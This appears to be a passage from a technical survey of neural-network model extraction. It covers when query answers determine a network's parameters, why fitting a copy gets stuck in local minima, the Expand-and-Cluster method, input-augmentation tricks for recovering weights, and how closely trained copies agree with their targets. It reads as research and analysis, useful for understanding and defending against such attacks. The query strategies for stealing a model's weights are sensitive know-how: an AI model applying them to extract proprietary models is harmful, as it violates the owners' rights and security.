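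ReLU networks are outside the theorem, because a function with a sharp bend isn't analytic. If an attacker queries a single unit, f(x) = max(0, x − t), at x = 1, 2 and 3, all three answers are zero whether the unknown threshold t is 4 or 5. However many queries the attacker fixes in advance, two different thresholds can both lie above the largest query. Sontag uses a smooth function with the same flat region to show that the result fails without analyticity. An attacker who can base later queries on earlier answers may still find the bend.

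It is not known in general when a deep ReLU network's outputs on a finite set of inputs determine its parameters. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) examines when the complete function determines them, and lists the finite-input question as open.

### The width of the copy

The comparison of equations and unknowns depends on how many hidden units the copy has. Tramèr and colleagues don't state this number separately for their network experiments, either in the paper or in the notes published with their code. They calculated the query budgets from 20 hidden units and aimed to extract a copy from the target's model class, which suggests that the copies also had 20. But *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2016 copies as overparameterised, meaning wider than their targets.

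A copy wider than the target can always represent it, since the extra units can have outgoing weights of zero, but it has more parameters to determine. With 40 hidden units, a copy of the Adult network would have 4,445 parameters, almost exactly the number of equations from 1,112 queries. With 80 units it would have 8,885, twice the number of equations, and many different copies could then fit the answers. Sontag's bound would rise to 17,609 queries, more than any of the four budgets. So the argument that the answers held enough information is strong only if the copies were about as narrow as the target.

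One copy in the 2016 paper was certainly wide, but its target was a softmax regression. Tramèr and colleagues fitted a network with 1,000 hidden units and 111,005 parameters to 5,300 answers from the Adult softmax model. The network agreed with the target on 99.5% of labels, with a total-variation distance of about 10⁻². A copy that was itself a softmax regression came far closer to the target with a tenth of the queries. The 5,300 answers gave only 21,200 equations, fewer than a fifth of the wide network's unknowns, so a lack of equations could explain its errors in this case.

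Martinelli and colleagues recovered the weights of several small networks by training wider copies, but they list the number of queries needed as an open question.

### When the answers are sufficient but training fails

Tramèr and colleagues warned that the fit might end in a local minimum, but they didn't test whether this had happened. One check would be to compare the copy's final loss with the lowest possible value. The attacker can calculate this value from the target's scores alone:

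L_min = −(1/n) Σₘ Σᵢ yₘᵢ log yₘᵢ

A final loss clearly above L_min would mean that the copy hadn't fitted the answers, because training was either unfinished or stuck. If the loss equaled L_min but the copy still made errors on other inputs, that would suggest a lack of information instead. Repeating the fit from several random starting points would help distinguish a poor local minimum from slow progress. The paper reports neither the final losses nor any repeated fits.

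Later theoretical work suggests that both kinds of failure occur when the number of queries is close to the number of unknowns. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) analyses how a large one-hidden-layer network learns from the answers of another network with the same architecture. With few answers, even the best possible learner recovers only certain non-linear combinations of the target's weights. With more answers, its hidden units can line up with those of the target, which the paper calls specialisation, but practical training algorithms may have difficulty finding this solution.

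Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to several hidden layers in *Statistical physics of deep learning*. They assumed random target weights and random inputs, with a hidden width proportional to the number of features and a number of examples comparable to the number of parameters. Their theory gives the lowest average error that any learner could achieve from the same data. In one set of simulations, the networks had 150 inputs, 75 hidden units and about 11,300 parameters. To reach the lowest error, the researchers started their sampling algorithm close to the target's weights, which an attacker can't do.

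From ordinary starting points, training algorithms could converge to worse solutions even when the data contained enough information to recover the target. This depended on the target, particularly on whether its output weights took only a few discrete values. Targets with more layers were harder to learn. The exact thresholds don't carry over to the 2016 experiment, because the simulated targets returned one noisy number per input, while the Adult network returned five precise scores.

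## How a hidden layer creates local minima

A network with two ReLU units is enough to prove that the loss for fitting a multilayer perceptron isn't convex. Let the target be

f(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂)

Its hidden units have incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose the copy has the same form, with both outgoing weights fixed at 1, so that only the incoming weights are unknown. The copy matches the target exactly if its first unit has weights (1, 0) and its second has (0, 1), and also if the two are swapped. Averaging these two solutions gives both units the weights (½, ½), and the copy then computes

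2·max(0, (x₁ + x₂)/2) = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

At x = (1, −1), the target returns 1 and the averaged copy returns 0. The squared loss ½(copy − target)² on this query is 0 at each solution and 0.5 halfway between them. A convex loss would also be 0 halfway, so this loss is not convex.

One such query is enough, but its two features must have opposite signs. If the two features have the same sign in every query, the averaged copy also gives the right answers. Averaged over standard Gaussian inputs (independent features with mean 0 and variance 1), the loss at the halfway point is ¼ − 1/(2π), or about 0.091.

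The argument also works for the cross-entropy loss and for larger networks. Both orderings of a perfect copy reach the lowest possible loss. If averaging their weights produces a network that gives different scores on even one query, the loss at that average is higher.

### Many equal solutions do no harm

Reordering a layer of 20 units gives 20! equivalent solutions. If the activation also allows sign flips, each unit doubles the count, for a total of 2²⁰ × 20!, or about 2.6 × 10²⁴. Tanh allows sign flips, and Martinelli and colleagues point out that the sigmoid does too, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z) and the output bias can absorb the constant. For ReLU units, each ordering gives a continuous family of solutions because every unit can be rescaled.

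An attacker needs only one of these solutions. Reordering divides the parameter space into 20! regions with identical loss surfaces, so it doesn't make bad solutions relatively more common, and a search is equally hard in every region.

The function (w² − 1)² is a simple example of harmless non-convexity. It has equal minima at w = 1 and w = −1, with a local maximum at zero. Gradient descent with small steps reaches one of the minima from any start except zero.

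Extra solutions can even help training. A wide network can duplicate a unit and split its outgoing weight between the copies, which gives it more ways to compute the same function. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* that the chance of starting within a given small distance of a global minimum grows with width once the network is wide enough. They also showed that some of the added solutions can have more even curvature, which lets gradient descent converge faster.

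Gradient descent can stall where the gradient is zero but the loss is above its minimum. Such a stationary point is a saddle if some small change to the parameters lowers the loss, and otherwise it is a non-global minimum. From a random start, gradient descent almost never ends at a saddle with a downward-curving direction, but it can slow down a lot nearby. An attacker who stops after a fixed number of epochs may mistake this delay for convergence. Once gradient descent reaches a non-global minimum, further training doesn't lower the loss.

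### Two units doing the work of one

The two-unit target also shows how a saddle arises. Under standard Gaussian inputs, the best copy with a single unit has weights of about (1.07, 1.07). This unit averages the two target units, and the loss is about 0.089. Splitting it into two units, each with half those weights, about (0.53, 0.53), leaves the copy's function unchanged and the gradient of the loss at zero. But the loss falls if one unit turns slightly towards (1, 0) and the other towards (0, 1), so the point is a saddle.

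Two units that start out identical receive identical gradients and never separate. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged et al., 2021) proves this for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It also proves that units that start out different never become identical in finite time, although they may approach each other as training converges.

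The theory covers networks with one hidden layer, no biases and a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU. It holds for any finite training set. At a stationary point of a narrow network, consider a hidden unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weights a. Splitting it into two units, each with incoming weights w, and with outgoing weights βa and (1 − β)a, leaves the network's function unchanged, so the errors on all the queries are also unchanged. The gradient for each new outgoing weight equals the old one, which was zero. The gradients for the two sets of incoming weights are β and 1 − β times the old one, so they are zero as well. The wider network therefore has a stationary point for every value of β.

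Şimşek and colleagues call these symmetry-induced critical points. They are a problem for a copy of the same width as the target. If two of the copy's 20 units coincide, it has only 19 distinct units to represent the target's 20. One of them may then average two target units, or a target unit may go unmatched.

The number of such points follows from counting the ways to assign the m units of the wide network to the r units of the narrow one, with every narrow unit used at least once:

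G(r, m) = Σᵢ (−1)^(r−i) · C(r, i) · i^m, for i from 1 to r

Here C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose i units from r. A network with three units can reproduce a two-unit network in 2³ − 2 = 6 ways. Each way gives a flat set of stationary points, because the outgoing weights can be split in any proportion.

A copy wider than the target has flat sets of global minima for the same reason. It can also have idle units, whose outgoing weights are zero or cancel out. Idle units are possible at a global minimum because the errors there are zero, which makes all the gradients zero. At a stationary point with errors left, an idle unit would usually receive a non-zero gradient, since using it could reduce the errors. For a two-unit target and a three-unit copy, idle units raise the number of flat sets of global minima from 6 to 12.

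When the target and the copy each have 20 units, every stationary point of a 19-unit network produces 9.5 times as many flat sets as there are global minima. Narrower networks add more. If each width from 1 to 19 has just one stationary point, counting reorderings of the same units as one, there are about 1,100 flat sets for every global minimum.

As the copy gets wider, the number of global minima grows faster. Under the same assumption, the formulas give a ratio below one once the copy is about 1.4 times as wide as a 30-unit target. For very wide targets, this threshold approaches 1.5 times the target's width. As the copy widens further, the ratio falls towards zero.

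These counts of flat sets don't measure how likely training is to reach one. Each narrower network may have many stationary points, and the wide network may have others that don't come from duplication. Many of the counted points are saddles, which slow training but don't trap it permanently. If the loss curves downwards in some direction at a saddle of the narrow network, it still does so after duplication. A local minimum of the narrow network can become either a saddle or a local minimum of the wider one.

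### When two units settle on one for good

Training can get permanently stuck with only two units. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues analysed this case for ReLU networks without biases in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026). They assumed unlimited Gaussian data and kept the copy's outgoing weights at their best values throughout training. This literature calls the target the "teacher" and the copy the "student".

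If the target's two outgoing weights have the same sign, every training path leads to a global minimum. If one is +1 and the other is −1, there are also local minima where both copy units align with the same target unit, leaving the other target unit unmatched. The more the two target units differ in direction, the fewer starting points lead to these local minima.

Finite data can add another kind of trap. A ReLU unit with a bias bends the function along a line or hyperplane, and training can push this bend past the edge of the data. The unit is then off for every query or on for every query. If it is off, it receives no gradient, so training can't move the bend back. For a one-unit target, Sandbrink and colleagues found no traps with unlimited Gaussian data, which has no edge. But with finite data and ordinary gradient flow, copy units that started at a large angle to the target unit often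 failed. An attacker who chooses the queries may be able to avoid some of these failures by spreading the inputs more widely.

### Traps that more queries do not remove

Other non-global minima remain even with unlimited data. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved this for networks that add up the outputs of ReLU units:

f(x) = Σᵢ max(0, vᵢ·x)

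The target's weight vectors vᵢ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The copy has the same form, and the loss is half the squared error, averaged over all standard Gaussian inputs. This average has an exact formula, so the proof involves no sample of queries. For two units with weight vectors w and v at an angle θ, the average product of their outputs is

‖w‖‖v‖ · (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / (2π)

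and the loss is a sum of such terms.

Safran and Shamir first ran gradient descent until the gradient was almost zero. To prove that a true minimum lay nearby, they bounded three quantities at that point: the length of the gradient (at most ε), the smallest upward curvature (at least λ) and the third derivatives (at most B). At a distance t in any direction, the loss changes by at least

−εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6

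If ε is small enough, this is positive on a small sphere around the point. The loss is then higher everywhere on the sphere than at its centre, so there must be a local minimum inside. They also showed that the loss at the centre was too high for this minimum to be global. They checked the bounds by computer with guaranteed precision to rule out rounding errors.

The proof covers every width from 6 to 20. It extends to inputs with more features than the target has units. It also extends to nearly all targets with random weights when the number of features is large, because random vectors are then almost at right angles to each other. With fewer than six units, gradient descent always seemed to reach a global minimum.

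The six-unit minimum shows how the trap works. Five of the copy's units nearly match their target units, with a weight of 0.99 on their own feature. The remaining unit should have a weight of 1 on the first feature, but its weight there is −0.60, so it points roughly the wrong way. This costs less than it might seem, because

max(0, z) = z + max(0, −z)

A reversed unit bends in the same place as the correct one and lacks only the linear term z. The other five units supply this term by each putting a weight of 0.308 on the first feature. Every unit is active for half of all inputs, so the copy's average slope along the first feature is ½(5 × 0.308 − 0.60) ≈ 0.47, close to the target's 0.5. Turning the reversed unit to the correct direction would upset this balance and raise the loss before lowering it.

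The loss at this minimum is 0.025, which means a mean squared error of 0.050. The target's output has a variance of 2.05, so the error is about 2.5% of the variance. A copy trapped in a local minimum can therefore approximate the target well without matching it exactly.

Gradient descent reached such minima more often as the networks grew. With 6 units, 0.3% of 1,000 runs ended in one, compared with 34.6% with 10 units and 94% with 20. At 20 units, the copies stuck in these minima had an average error of about 1% of the target's variance.

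More Gaussian queries would not remove these minima, since the loss already averages over every Gaussian input. The loss on a large finite sample would normally have a minimum close to each of them, because the averaged loss curves upwards there in every direction and a small change to the loss can't remove such a minimum. Exact answers on all Gaussian inputs determine the function, so a shortage of information can't be the cause.

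The result doesn't apply directly to the 2016 attacks by Tramèr and colleagues, which targeted classifiers trained on data and fitted several scores per query rather than one raw output. Changing the inputs or loss function changes the loss surface. The proof shows that unlimited answers don't guarantee success, but it doesn't show that any of the 2016 copies got stuck in a local minimum.

### Families of minima

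Arjevani and Field (2021), in *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, later derived formulas for several families of these minima, again with unlimited Gaussian data and target weight vectors at right angles. The minima remained even when training also adjusted the outgoing weights.

*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) classifies the minima by the number of reversed units. It makes the same assumptions about the data and the target, but fixes all the outgoing weights at 1. Under Gaussian inputs, the loss depends only on the overlaps (scaled dot products) between weight vectors, so the number of features does not appear in it. The researchers noticed in simulations that the overlaps followed a block pattern, with one set of values for the reversed units and another for the rest. They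 imposed this pattern on a copy of the same width as the target, which left 11 equations that they solved numerically.

The table's second and third columns come from Arjevani and Field's formulas, where h is the hidden width of both networks. The last column shows where 10,000 random starts ended in Huang and colleagues' simulations with 17 units.

| Reversed units | Approximate loss for large h | Equivalent minima per global minimum, h = 17 | Share of runs, h = 17 |
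|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 0 | 1 | 13.1% |
| 1 | 0.30/h | 17 | 27.5% |
| 2 | 0.59/h | 136 | 29.1% |
| 3 | 0.89/h | 680 | 18.9% |
| 4 | not given | not given | 7.6% |

Each reversed unit adds about the same amount to the loss. This amount shrinks as the network widens, because more units contribute to the missing linear term. The loss formulas are accurate only for wide networks. At six units, the first formula gives 0.050, twice the value Safran and Shamir found. Their trapped copies with 17 units had an average loss of 0.027. The trapped runs in the table had about two reversed units on average, which suggests a loss of roughly 0.012 per reversed unit at this width.

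The number of minima of each kind is a poor predictor of how often training ends in that kind. There are 40 times as many minima with three reversed units as with one, but fewer runs ended in those with three.

Arjevani and Field describe a second group of minima in which all or nearly all the units are reversed. The loss at these minima approaches ½ − 1/π, or about 0.18, as the network gets wider, rather than shrinking to zero. Random starts seem to lead to the first group more often, for reasons that are not yet clear.

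The final losses in the simulations clustered at the levels Huang and colleagues had predicted. With random targets of 196 to 784 features, the levels were blurred but still present. But the classification depends on the assumed block pattern and doesn't rule out other minima. It is also specific to ReLU and similar activations. In a few runs with an S-shaped activation and weight vectors of fixed length, the researchers found local minima without any reversed units.

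At equal width, about 13% of runs reached a global minimum whether or not the outgoing weights were trained. Adding one unit to the copy made the minima with a single reversed unit unstable and raised the success rate to about 60%, but minima with two or more reversed units remained in altered form.

Curvature does little to distinguish good minima from bad ones. Arjevani and Field proved that, when the outgoing weights are fixed, the curvatures at the two kinds differ only by terms that shrink as the network widens. The loss is a better guide because the attacker knows its lowest possible value.

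### When gradient descent provably succeeds

Non-convexity alone doesn't doom the fit. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2023), in *On the Impact of Overparameterization*, studied networks whose units square their input:

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ (wⱼ·x)²

If W is the matrix with columns wⱼ/√m, the output is xᵀZx with Z = WWᵀ. The weights affect the function only through Z. For standard Gaussian inputs and unlimited data, the loss is

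½‖Z − Z\*‖² + ¼(tr(Z − Z\*))²

where Z\* is the target's matrix, ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is convex in Z, although not in the weights. The proof shows that every local minimum in the weights is global. If the copy has at least as many units as the target, gradient flow from a random start reaches Z = Z\* with probability one. A narrower copy can't match the target, but if the non-zero eigenvalues of Z\* are all different, it recovers the directions with the largest ones.

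The copy then computes the target's function exactly, but its weight vectors can differ from the target's because many matrices W give the same Z. An attacker wouldn't need gradient descent here, because each exact answer is a linear equation in the entries of Z, so d(d+1)/2 suitable queries determine the function. Logistic regression can also be reduced to linear equations in the unknowns, but networks of ReLU units in general can't.

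Other guarantees depend on the starting point or the width. Safran and Shamir cite proofs that gradient descent succeeds on their type of ReLU network if it starts close enough to a global minimum, but an attacker who doesn't know the weights can't choose such a start. Şimşek and colleagues cite proofs that gradient flow reaches a global minimum in very wide networks. If such a proof covers only a finite training set, the copy can still be wrong on other inputs. Many of the proofs also let the width grow without limit, so they give little guidance on how wide a copy of a 20-unit target must be.

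## Training a wider copy and reducing it to the original size

An attacker whose copy will not fit the target's answers can make the copy wider than the target, train it until it fits, and then remove the surplus units. Martinelli and colleagues turned this idea into a method called Expand-and-Cluster. They trained copies of different widths on the same answers, so their experiments also test whether training fails because of local minima or a lack of information. The overparameterisation factor ρ is the copy's hidden width divided by the target's, so a copy with ρ = 4 has four times as many hidden units as the target.

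### The same answers, different widths

The researchers built 150 small targets, each with one hidden layer and one output. The targets had 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 inputs and 2, 4 or 8 hidden units, with ten targets for each combination. Their activation was

g(z) = softplus(z) + σ(4z), where softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z)

Softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU. The targets were designed to be hard. Before rescaling, every incoming weight was −1, 0 or 1 and every bias was one of five evenly spaced values, so many units switched on along parallel lines. With few inputs, the output could rise and fall several times across the input space, like a checkerboard.

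Martinelli and colleagues trained each copy on 30,000 answers to random inputs. To distinguish real minima from places where training was merely slow, they followed the gradient with a differential-equation solver, then switched to methods that also use or estimate curvature. They counted a loss as zero if the root-mean-square error was at most 10⁻¹⁴, near the limit of the computer's numerical precision.

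For one target with 4 inputs and 4 hidden units, none of 20 copies with 4 hidden units reached zero loss. The method recovered a 4-unit network with zero loss every time it started from copies with 8, 16 or 32 hidden units.

A lack of data can't explain the failures. This target has 25 unknown parameters, so the copies had 1,200 queries per unknown. Because the activation is analytic and the inputs vary continuously, Sontag's theorem guarantees that 51 queries are enough to determine the function among networks of this size. Even for the widest copies in the experiment, which had 64 hidden units and 2,177 parameters, 4,355 queries are enough. The failed copies also didn't match the answers they had trained on, whereas having too few answers would have made those answers easier to fit.

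A wide copy might succeed simply because it contains more random units, like several attempts in one. The researchers tested this on a target with 16 inputs and 4 hidden units, using the same amount of computation for both widths. Only 2 of 1,024 same-size copies matched the target, compared with 72 of 128 copies at ρ = 8. If a wide copy were equivalent to eight independent same-size attempts, about 1.6% of the wide copies would have matched the target instead of 56%.

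Same-size copies succeed more often on easier targets. Sandbrink and colleagues trained thousands of them on ReLU targets with 4 inputs and 4 units, and between 54% and 81% reached a global minimum, depending on the arrangement of the target's weights. An attacker facing such a target could restart training a few times. Sandbrink and colleagues also raised the success rate by training the output weights faster and the hidden biases more slowly, which kept more units from drifting past the edge of the data. Switching to Adam, a variant of gradient descent, didn't help.

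### What a perfect wide copy contains

Consider a target with one input, two hidden units and no biases:

f(x) = 3g(2x) − g(x)

The following six-unit copy computes the same function:

| Copy unit | Incoming weight | Outgoing weight | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Duplicate of the first target unit |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Duplicate of the first target unit |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | Copy of the second target unit |
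| 4 | 5 | 4 | Cancels unit 5 |
| 5 | 5 | −4 | Cancels unit 4 |
| 6 | −3 | 0 | Idle |

The duplicates' outgoing weights add up to 3, and the last three units contribute nothing.

A copy with zero loss on every input can't leave out a target unit. Şimşek and colleagues proved this for networks with one hidden layer, no biases and a smooth activation without symmetry around zero, such as g. The reason is easiest to see with one input. Subtract the target from the copy and combine all units that have the same incoming weight. If the two functions are equal, then

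Σᵢ cᵢ g(wᵢx) = 0 for every x

The weights wᵢ are all different, and cᵢ is the copy's total outgoing weight for wᵢ minus the target's. Differentiating n times and setting x = 0 gives

g⁽ⁿ⁾(0) · Σᵢ cᵢwᵢⁿ = 0

For g, g⁽ⁿ⁾(0) is non-zero for infinitely many even n and infinitely many odd n, so the sum must be zero for all of these n. When n is large, the wᵢ with the largest absolute value dominates the sum, so its cᵢ must be zero. If two weights share the largest absolute value, such as 5 and −5, the even n force their coefficients to add up to zero and the odd n force them to be equal, so both are zero. The same argument then applies to each next largest weight in turn. A weight of zero comes last, and its coefficient is zero because g(0) is non-zero.

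In the example, the outgoing weights of the copy's units with incoming weight 2 must therefore add up to 3, so the copy must have at least one such unit. If the copy has units with an incoming weight that the target doesn't use, their outgoing weights must add up to zero for each such incoming weight. With several inputs, the argument works along a line through the origin on which distinct weight vectors give distinct slopes.

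Şimşek and colleagues also observed this structure in trained networks. They fitted 50 ten-unit networks to a four-unit target, and all 50 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Every one of the 500 hidden units either copied a target unit or belonged to a group that contributed nothing. The units in these groups included 34 that contributed nothing individually and 54 that cancelled in pairs.

Martinelli and colleagues catalogued the other combinations that the symmetries of more common activations allow. Tanh and sigmoid units allow sign flips. Two opposed ReLU or softplus units can together produce a linear function, which can correct a unit whose incoming weights have the opposite sign from its target's. In a network with biases, a unit whose incoming weights are all zero adds a constant, which the output bias can absorb. An attacker can therefore recover incoming weights only up to sign for these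 activations, and for ReLU also only up to a positive scale.

### Finding the units that copies share

Trained copies rarely reach exactly zero loss, so duplicates match only approximately and surplus units don't cancel perfectly. Expand-and-Cluster gets round this by comparing several copies. Each copy should contain all the target's units, while the surplus units tend to point in different directions from one copy to the next. The procedure has six steps:

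1. Train a series of wider and wider copies for a short time, and choose a width at which the loss gets close to zero. The attacker doesn't need to know the target's width.
2. Train N copies of this width from different random starts, minimising the squared difference between their logits and the target's.
3. Pool the hidden units of all the copies and group those with similar incoming weights. If the activation leaves signs ambiguous, first flip the weight vectors to a common orientation. For ReLU, compare only their directions.
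4. Discard groups with fewer than γN members, where γ is a chosen fraction, and groups whose members point in clearly different directions.
5. Merge each remaining group into one unit, taking its weights from the copy with the lowest loss. If that copy has duplicates in the group, average their incoming weights and add up their outgoing weights.
6. Fine-tune the smaller network on the target's answers.

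For ReLU and similar activations, a linear regression after the merging step restores any straight-line part that the discarded units supplied.

For a four-unit target, the researchers trained 20 copies at ρ = 4, with 320 hidden units in total. With γ = 0.8, they kept only groups with at least 16 members. A real target unit should appear at least once in each copy, and so at least 20 times in total, while a surplus direction would be kept only if it recurred by chance in many copies.

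At ρ = 4, the method recovered 118 of the 150 targets with zero loss. It found the right width for 111 and up to four units too many for the other seven. The extra units were easy to recognise as constant or cancelling.

Ordinary pruning deletes weights or units that seem unimportant, which can change the network's output even when merging would not. In the six-unit example, deleting unit 2 removes 2g(2x) from the output, but merging it with unit 1 changes nothing. Deleting only one of the two cancelling units would also cause a large error. Martinelli and colleagues tried three pruning methods on wide copies of a tanh network with 128 hidden units. None produced a network of the right size whose outputs were close to the target's.

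Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, found a similar limit. They trained copies of increasing width and counted the directions in parameter space needed to preserve each copy's performance. Each extra unit added 21 parameters. It added about 10.8 important directions while the copy was narrower than the target, but only 1.7 once the copy reached the target's width. Three pruning methods that didn't retrain the network still had to keep more parameters as width increased further, though recalculating the output weights after pruning closed much of the gap.

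Near-duplicates can also be misleading. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, found that training often brings two units' incoming weights together while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions. For example,

100g(2.01x) − 100g(2x) ≈ x·g′(2x)

Merging these units would delete a useful term, even though they look like a cancelling pair. The loss falls so slowly along such a path that training can appear to have settled in a flat local minimum.

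### Why crowded units are harder to recover

The wider copies of the 150 targets were harder to train to zero loss when the target had many hidden units per input. With two inputs and incoming weights of −1, 0 or 1, a unit's boundary can run in only four directions (horizontal, vertical and the two diagonals). With eight units, some boundaries must therefore be parallel, and neighbouring ones can be only 0.58 apart in an input range of 3.46. A copy unit between two parallel boundaries can partly fit both. Moving it towards one may raise the error unless another unit makes up for the worse fit to the other.

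With 32 inputs, random weight vectors are usually nearly perpendicular to each other. Each target unit therefore affects the output more distinctly, and copy units can align with the target units more independently. The method recovered 28 of the 30 targets with eight inputs at both ρ = 4 and ρ = 8.

The experiments by Sandbrink and colleagues show the effect of crowding on same-size ReLU copies with two inputs. In one set of targets, the units pointed in directions as different as possible, with equal numbers of positive and negative outgoing weights. In another, all the weight vectors lay within 22.5° of a common direction and all the outgoing weights were positive. The table gives the share of completed runs that reached a global minimum:

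| Hidden units | Very different directions | Random directions | Similar directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72% | 67% | 52% |
| 4 | 65% | 48% | 31% |
| 8 | 50% | 27% | 8% |
| 16 | 3% | 10% | 1% |

Fewer than a fifth of the 16-unit runs finished, so the last row is less reliable. More inputs usually raised the success rate, but for four units with similar directions, it rose from 31% with two inputs to 63% with eight, then fell to 48% with 16.

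Some wide copies may have failed because their training had not finished. Martinelli and colleagues continued several runs for a target with two inputs and eight hidden units, and the loss was still falling slowly after more than a day of computation.

### Networks trained on images

The researchers then applied the method to networks trained on three sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) and colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They queried each target with its own training images and trained copies with ρ = 4. Same-size copies of the MNIST targets usually got stuck at a high loss, except with tanh activations.

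Selected results follow. The width ratio is the recovered network's width divided by the target's, and the error is the root-mean-square difference between their logits. The cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between a recovered weight vector and the original.

| Images | Activation | Target width | Width ratio | Logit error | Mean cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | g | 256 | 1.008 | 0.0015 | 0.00021 |
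| MNIST | tanh | 128 | 1.04 | 0.0017 | 0.00013 |
| MNIST | ReLU | 64 | 1.12 | 0.0082 | 0.00046 |
| FashionMNIST | g | 64 | 1.04 | 0.0005 | 0.00003 |
| FashionMNIST | softplus | 64 | 1.28 | 0.0037 | 0.0015 |
| CIFAR-10 | g | 64 | 1.00 | 0.0037 | 0.0050 |
| CIFAR-10 | softplus | 64 | 1.06 | 0.0071 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 64 | 1.92 | 0.0023 | 0.0024 |

A distance of 0.00021 corresponds to an angle of about 1.2°, and 0.014 to about 9.6°. The logit errors are small enough that most labels should agree. But they are far above the 10⁻¹⁴ threshold in the synthetic experiments, so these copies are close approximations rather than exact recoveries.

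The method recovered width least accurately for ReLU on CIFAR-10, where it returned about 123 units instead of 64. The extracted network still reproduced the logits closely, so an attacker who only wanted the function would lose little. ReLU has more symmetries than the other activations, which gives surplus units more ways to combine. But the ReLU network for MNIST was only 12% too wide, and the paper doesn't establish why CIFAR-10 was different.

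For a softplus target on MNIST, the paper's main table gives a mean cosine distance of 0.00014, but its appendix gives a mean of 0.011 and a worst case of 0.68. If the appendix is right, the method missed at least one unit.

An attacker may not need the original training images. Pictures of clothing worked about as well as digits as queries for recovering a 64-unit MNIST network, giving a width ratio of 1.11 and a logit error of 0.0011.

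### When the queries hold too little information

The 256-unit MNIST target has 203,530 parameters, and the attack queried it with 60,000 images, or 0.29 queries per parameter. Each answer contains ten logits, so there were about 2.9 equations per parameter. A 512-unit target has 407,050 parameters, so the same number of queries gives about 1.5 equations per parameter.

Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries* that the method failed on this larger target. The copies' mean squared error was about 10⁻⁴ on the digit images but about 5 on clothing images, so they had fitted the target's answers without learning its function. In the synthetic experiments, the failed copies couldn't fit the answers at all.

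The researchers then tripled the number of queries by altering the original images in different ways:

| Queries | Number | Mean cosine distance | Largest cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 60,000 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| With random rotations | 180,000 | 0.018 | 0.87 |
| Patchworks of image pieces | 180,000 | 0.0053 | 0.58 |
| With brightening and darkening noise | 180,000 | 0.000000025 | 0.00000033 |

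Only training on the last set recovered every unit. For each image, the researchers made two versions, one with a random amount between 0 and 1 added to every pixel and one with such an amount subtracted. On average, this shifts a hidden unit's input up or down by half the sum of its weights, so the answers reveal more of its activation curve. Copies trained with noise between −1 and 1 failed, because that noise averages zero and its effects on the 784 pixels largely cancel.

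The failed copies of the 512-unit target also had a higher training loss than those of the 256-unit target, so incomplete training may have contributed. But the same method succeeded with better queries, which suggests that missing information was the main cause.

An attacker can start with few images if they vary them enough. Starting from 5,000 digits, Beiser and colleagues recovered targets with up to 32 units without altering the images, and up to 256 units by adding the brightening and darkening noise. To recover the 512-unit target, they made patchworks from pieces of nine images and then added the noise. This took about 180,000 queries, or 0.44 per unknown parameter.

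No theory yet predicts these budgets. Martinelli and colleagues also leave open which inputs are informative and how an attacker without the training data should generate them.

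## Why trained copies stop short of full agreement

Expand-and-Cluster trains many wide copies for a long time, and its targets have a single hidden layer. A more ordinary attack targets a larger network and trains one copy, with standard settings, on natural images or text. The copy often becomes about as accurate as the target, but the two still give different labels to several percent of inputs, and sometimes to more than 20%.

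### Learning the task without learning the target

Two accurate models agree on most inputs even if neither has learned from the other. If the target is right on a fraction a of inputs and the copy on a fraction b, both are right, and so agree, on at least a + b − 1 of them. Two models with 95% accuracy therefore agree on at least 90% of inputs.

Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image classifier with 193 million parameters, which its developers had trained on a billion Instagram photographs. They trained a copy on the classifier's answers to 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and it reached 96.2% agreement with the classifier on a loose measure that considers the five highest-ranked classes. A network of the same design, trained on ImageNet's own labels without querying the classifier, reached 95.1% agreement.

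Attackers can exploit this overlap to save queries. MixMatch is a semi-supervised method, meaning that it learns from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. It guesses labels for the unlabelled images and trains on those guesses, along with altered versions of the images. Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker all the target's training images without their labels, and let it query the target on only some of them. The images were house numbers (SVHN) and photographs (CIFAR-10), each in ten classes. The table gives agreement on test images:

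| Images | Queries | Ordinary training | MixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 250 | 79.5% | 96.4% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 89.9% | 97.5% |
| SVHN | 4,000 | 94.7% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 53.6% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 74.0% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 87.4% | 94.0% |

MixMatch did better with 250 queries than ordinary training did with 4,000. But on SVHN, increasing the number of queries from 1,000 to 4,000 improved its result by less than 0.2 percentage points. The unlabelled images help the copy learn the task but carry no information about the target's mistakes. The SVHN target classified 97.4% of test images correctly, so a perfect classifier built without querying it would also have agreed with it on 97.4%, almost exactly the agreement MixMatch achieved.

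### Same seeds, different copies

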